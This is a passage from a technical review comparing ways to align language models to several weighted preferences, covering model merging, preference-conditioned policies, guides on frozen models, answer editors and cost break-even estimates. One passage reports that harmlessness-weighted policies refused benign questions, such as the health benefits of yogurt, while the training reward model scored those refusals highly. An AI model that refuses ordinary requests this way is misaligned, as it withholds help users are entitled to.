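The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal weights, averaging these points gives (2, 0), where the mean reward is −3.5. The mean reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The best q is closer to the second reward's preferred value of −1 because that reward is four times as sensitive to q, which plain averaging doesn't account for.

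Their remedy, Bone Soup, tunes each copy on a mixture of the rewards. With mixtures of 60/40 and 40/60, the average of the two copies is (2, −0.58), almost the best point. However, extreme preferences lie outside the range of the mixtures. If the copies use 70/30 and 30/70, a user who wants 90/10 needs merging coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. The choice of mixture made little difference in the question-answering tests of *Merge and Guide*, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that 60/40 mixtures made the front collapse on assistant dialogues.

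### Policies that read the preference vector

A single model can also take the weights as an input. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO this way, so one training run covers all the trade-offs. A second version also takes DPO's temperature as an input, so the user can adjust it after training.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, write the weights at the start of the prompt and train with reinforcement learning. Their method, MOC, combines the usual weighted reward with a penalty,

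max(0, D − 0.1),

where D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. MOC first rescales the rewards so that the running average becomes 1 and a reward two standard deviations below it becomes 0. This has an odd consequence. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a policy with average rewards on both objectives has D = 0.25, and it can reduce the penalty by getting worse. Still, the penalty helped in practice. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, removing it cut the HV from 10.9 to 6.3, and the rank correlation between the requested and obtained trade-offs fell from 0.96 to 0.56.

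MAESTRO, the October 2026 method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, changes which preference vectors the model practises on. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to 1, with one parameter a_i per objective. After each batch it updates

a_i ← a_i · exp(−η g_i),

where g_i estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if a_i increased, and η is a step size. The distribution therefore shifts towards the vectors that the model currently serves worst. Compared with three fixed distributions, this helped modestly when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and much more when they were humour and helpfulness.

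The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes the model on answers with their reward scores written in the prompt, and Panacea feeds the preference weights into an adapter. The training times are for the harmlessness and helpfulness preferences.

| Method | GPU-hours | HV, harmless–helpful | HV, humour–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run for each of 11 vectors | 101.9 | – | – |
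| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Bone Soup | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 |

### Adapters on fixed base weights

"Retraining" is imprecise for most of these methods, because MOC and all the methods in the table train LoRA adapters and leave the stored original weights unchanged. Unlike a guide, an ordinary LoRA adapter can be merged into the weights, after which it adds no computation per token.

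Adapters can also be far smaller than LoRA's. LoRA-XS replaces a weight matrix W with W + UΣRVᵀ, where U, Σ and V come from the largest components of W itself and training adjusts only the small square matrix R. TinyLoRA goes further and sets

R = v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u,

where the matrices P_i are random and fixed. The whole network shares the numbers v_i, so the entire adapter can be a single number.

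With so few numbers to train, gradients are unnecessary. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian optimisation instead. They try a setting of these numbers, measure the share of maths problems the model solves, and fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to all the results so far. Random draws from this distribution determine which setting to try next, so the search favours settings that look good or whose results are still uncertain. For adapters of up to four numbers, the method generally matched or beat the reinforcement learning method GRPO with about 30% of its training computation. The tests covered ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but only one objective, correct maths answers. With conflicting preferences, the simplest extension would repeat the search for each preference vector.

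### A second model that rewrites the answers

MetaAligner leaves the base model completely alone and edits its answers. To train it, Yang and colleagues take a preference pair, use the worse answer as the draft y₀ and the better one as the target y, and list the objectives O on which the target wins. The loss is

−log π_M(y | question, y₀, O),

where π_M is the editor. They also train on pairs that tie on some objectives, with an instruction to make the draft equally good instead of better.

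The comparison with retraining used LLaMA2-Chat-7B as the base model. GPT-4 judged whether each system's answers beat the reference answers in two datasets, and the table shows the win rates in percent, averaged over the objectives. The figures for the unmodified model come from subtracting the reported gains. MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives, trains one model per preference vector.

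| System | GPU-hours | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 56.6 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on summed rewards | 1,892 | 63.8 | 31.4 |
| MODPO | 406 | 69.0 | 34.1 |
| RiC | 247 | 72.7 | 31.5 |
| MetaAligner, 1.1B | 120 | 71.5 | 28.3 |
| MetaAligner, 7B | 243 | 80.8 | 49.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter editor clearly beats the retrained models and costs about as much as the cheapest of them. But the reinforcement learning baseline looks poorly tuned, since it won only 51.2% of comparisons on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, while the unmodified model won 55%. GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, so on that dataset the editor was judged by the same model whose preferences it had been trained on. The editor also has an advantage at generation because it gets a second attempt at every answer.

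He and colleagues found almost the reverse on HH-RLHF, with HVs of 10.22 for MOC, 3.75 for MODPO and 3.41 for MetaAligner. This comparison is no fairer, because they trained MODPO for a single preference vector and MetaAligner takes no numerical weights, so neither could produce a full range of trade-offs. That can lower their HV. In the HV example with the results (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), the middle result alone has an HV of 4, while all three together have 6.

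### Guided frozen models against retrained ones

In the results from earlier sections, Xu and colleagues' guided models performed almost as well as retrained ones, but LARA did worse than Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model.

*Merge and Guide* tests the effect of freezing most directly. Using Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts, the researchers compared a single static model, guided at various strengths, with models merged afresh for each preference vector. The static model's results stayed in small clusters, while the merged models traced a wider and better front. The researchers' explanation is that a guide can only reweight the tokens that the base model proposes, so if these are all poor, the result will be too.

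That is a real limit, but the experiment may overstate it. The static systems varied the strength of guidance, while the merged ones varied the preference vector, which is a different kind of control. The task is also unusual. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that the reward models for summary quality and faithfulness ranked two summaries the same way 44% of the time, which is close to chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness the figure was 26%, so those preferences conflict much more. On the safety task, with different guides, the frozen systems of Xie and colleagues (the UniARM group) had much higher HVs than Rewarded Soups.

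Guidance can also improve a model that has already been retrained. The next table gives HVs from *Merge and Guide*. The guides are value functions, and the last row gives the result of merging them into one.

| System | Helpful–harmless | Helpful–humour | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per preference vector | 5.84 | 8.39 | 2.03 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| MOD | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
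| Bone Soup | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| Bone Soup with separate guides | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| Bone Soup with one merged guide | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |

Separate guides raised Bone Soup's HV by 16% for humour, 4% for harmlessness and less than 1% for summaries. The merged guide took less compute to run but made the summaries slightly worse. The first row is surprisingly low, since training for the exact weighting ought to be the best option. This may be partly because that method contributed at most six points to each front, while the others contributed up to eleven.

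The most useful comparison, between a guided frozen model and a policy that takes the preference vector as input, is missing. Xie and colleagues tested UniARM against merged and mixed copies but not against such a policy, and the tests of MOC and MAESTRO include such policies but no guided frozen model. Xie and colleagues also left out Rewarded Soups and MOD for the 13- and 65-billion-parameter base models because training them would have taken too much compute. That is understandable, but freezing has the most to offer for large models, and the experiments don't show how much quality is lost by freezing them.

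Comparing HVs across papers cannot fill the gap either. Rewarded Soups scored 68.5 in the UniARM experiment, 8.8 in MAESTRO's and 6.1 in the table above. Ratios to a shared baseline do not help, because they depend on the reference point. A system with rewards of (2, 2) has four times the HV of one with (1, 1) if the reference point is (0, 0), but only 2.25 times if it is (−1, −1).

### What the scores measure

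In the UniARM safety experiment, open reward models both label the training pairs and score the final answers. Where these are the same models, HV partly measures how well a guide imitates the model that labelled its training data, including that model's mistakes. This affects every system trained on those labels, so it doesn't necessarily change their ranking. However, UniARM's global loss uses labels based on the weighted sum of the scores, which is very close to what MIP measures. PARM and GenARM were not trained on those labels, so some of UniARM's lead could come from this closer match to the test.

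Retrained models have the same weakness, arguably a worse one, because reinforcement learning optimises the reward model's score directly. MOC, MAESTRO and *Merge and Guide* all used the same two GPT-2 reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Merge and Guide*, these give the higher score to the answer people preferred only about 73% of the time.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* found that, on HH-RLHF, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, but a held-out reward model, one not used in training, gave them low scores. When the researchers rescored all the answers with held-out models, MAESTRO kept its lead and RiC's front collapsed. *Merge and Guide* used GPT-4 as an outside judge, and its guided system still beat Rewarded Soups, though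 the results no longer followed the requested weights in perfect order. The UniARM results also need to be checked with a model that was not used in training.

The test of unseen preferences in *One Model for All* is also easier than it sounds. MOC trained on weights in steps of 0.1, so any new weighting of two objectives is within 0.05 of one used in training.

Many of the base models are old, too. The UniARM experiments used Alpaca and Tulu 2, both from 2023. In 2026, MAESTRO still used LLaMA-2-7B, and *LLMdoctor* (2026), which tests guided decoding against DPO and Rewarded Soups, used LLaMA-7B for most of its experiments. He et al. tried MOC on two newer models, both from 2024, and got HVs of 10.4 with Llama-3-8B and 10.9 with Qwen2.5, compared with 10.2 with Llama-2. They ran the baselines only on Llama-2.

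The age of the base model matters because newer models follow instructions better. In MAESTRO's tests, writing the preference weights in the prompt of an untrained LLaMA-2 barely changed its answers, while a trained policy covered four to five times the range. A current model might respond much more to the same prompt. Any new comparison of guides and retraining should include plain prompting, which requires no training.

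### When retraining becomes cheaper

Retraining is a one-off cost, while a guide adds computation to every token. Retraining becomes cheaper once the number of generated tokens passes

(retraining cost − guide's training cost) / guide's running cost per token.

A rough estimate can use MAESTRO's 8.95 GPU-hours as the time needed to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model for two objectives. Chen and colleagues needed 1.6 hours to train each ARM, so this estimate assumes that training a joint 7-billion-parameter guide takes 3.2 GPU-hours. It also assumes that one GPU serving many users at once can run the guide at 1,000 tokens per second, or 3.6 million tokens per hour, and that all GPU-hours cost the same. The break-even point is then (8.95 − 3.2) × 3.6 million, or about 21 million tokens. At 200 tokens per answer, that is roughly 100,000 answers, which a popular service could produce in a day.

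| Case | Retraining, GPU-hours | Guide training, GPU-hours | Break-even, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, one conditioned policy | 8.95 | 3.2 | 21 million |
| 70B base, one conditioned policy | 89.5 | 3.2 | 311 million |
| 7B base, 11 separate models | 101.9 | 3.2 | 355 million |
| 7B base, expensive guides | 8.95 | 44 | none: retraining is always cheaper |

The second row assumes that the compute needed for retraining grows in proportion to the size of the model. The last row uses the 22 GPU-hours that *Merge and Guide* reports for each value model, so training a guide does not always take less compute than retraining. The break-even volumes in the first three rows double if the guide runs twice as fast, and halve if there are two separate guides instead of one.

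Methods that generate many candidates reach the break-even point much sooner. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra answers for each one it returns. If the base model generates 1,000 tokens per second and we ignore scoring, retraining becomes more efficient after about 2.1 million tokens, or 11,000 answers.

These figures leave out failed runs, the search for good settings and staff time, all of which can easily exceed 9 GPU-hours. They also leave out the memory for a 7-billion-parameter guide, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision for as long as the service runs.

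### Choosing between them

How often the preference weights change now matters little, since a conditioned policy also accepts new ones with every prompt. Changes to the objectives matter more, because a new objective may take only one more small guide, while a conditioned policy normally needs another training run. A conditioned policy can sometimes handle a new objective without retraining, though. In MAESTRO, a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of the front for humour and helpfulness. If the objectives change every month, the break-even volume has to be reached within the month.

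Access to the model can determine which methods are possible. Retraining requires either the model's weights or a tuning service offered by its owner. Guiding the model's output token by token is impossible through an interface that returns only text.

When speed matters, a merged adapter or a conditioned policy is the safest choice, since each runs as a single model. Running a small guide alongside a large base model adds a modest delay. MetaAligner adds a longer one because it cannot start until the draft is complete, and the user sees nothing before then.

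The choice also depends on how far the desired behaviour is from what the base model already does. A simple test is to sample 1,000 answers and count the good ones. If 200 are good, there are plenty for reweighting to favour. If none are, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and best-of-16 would find a good answer less than 5% of the time. A token-by-token guide can do better, but it would have to steer so strongly that errors in its scores become dangerous. Retraining is then the better option, perhaps with a guide added for preferences that vary between users.

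Reweighting cannot supply a fact that neither the base model nor the guide contains, so adding one requires either a prompt that includes it or training on new text. It is less clear that improving a skill requires such training. Kulkarni and colleagues note that TinyLoRA keeps much of the benefit of full fine-tuning in mathematics with as little as one trainable number. One number can hardly store new mathematics, so most of that gain must come from abilities the model already had. For improvements of this kind, a frozen model with a good guide may lose little compared with full retraining, so it makes sense to try one first.
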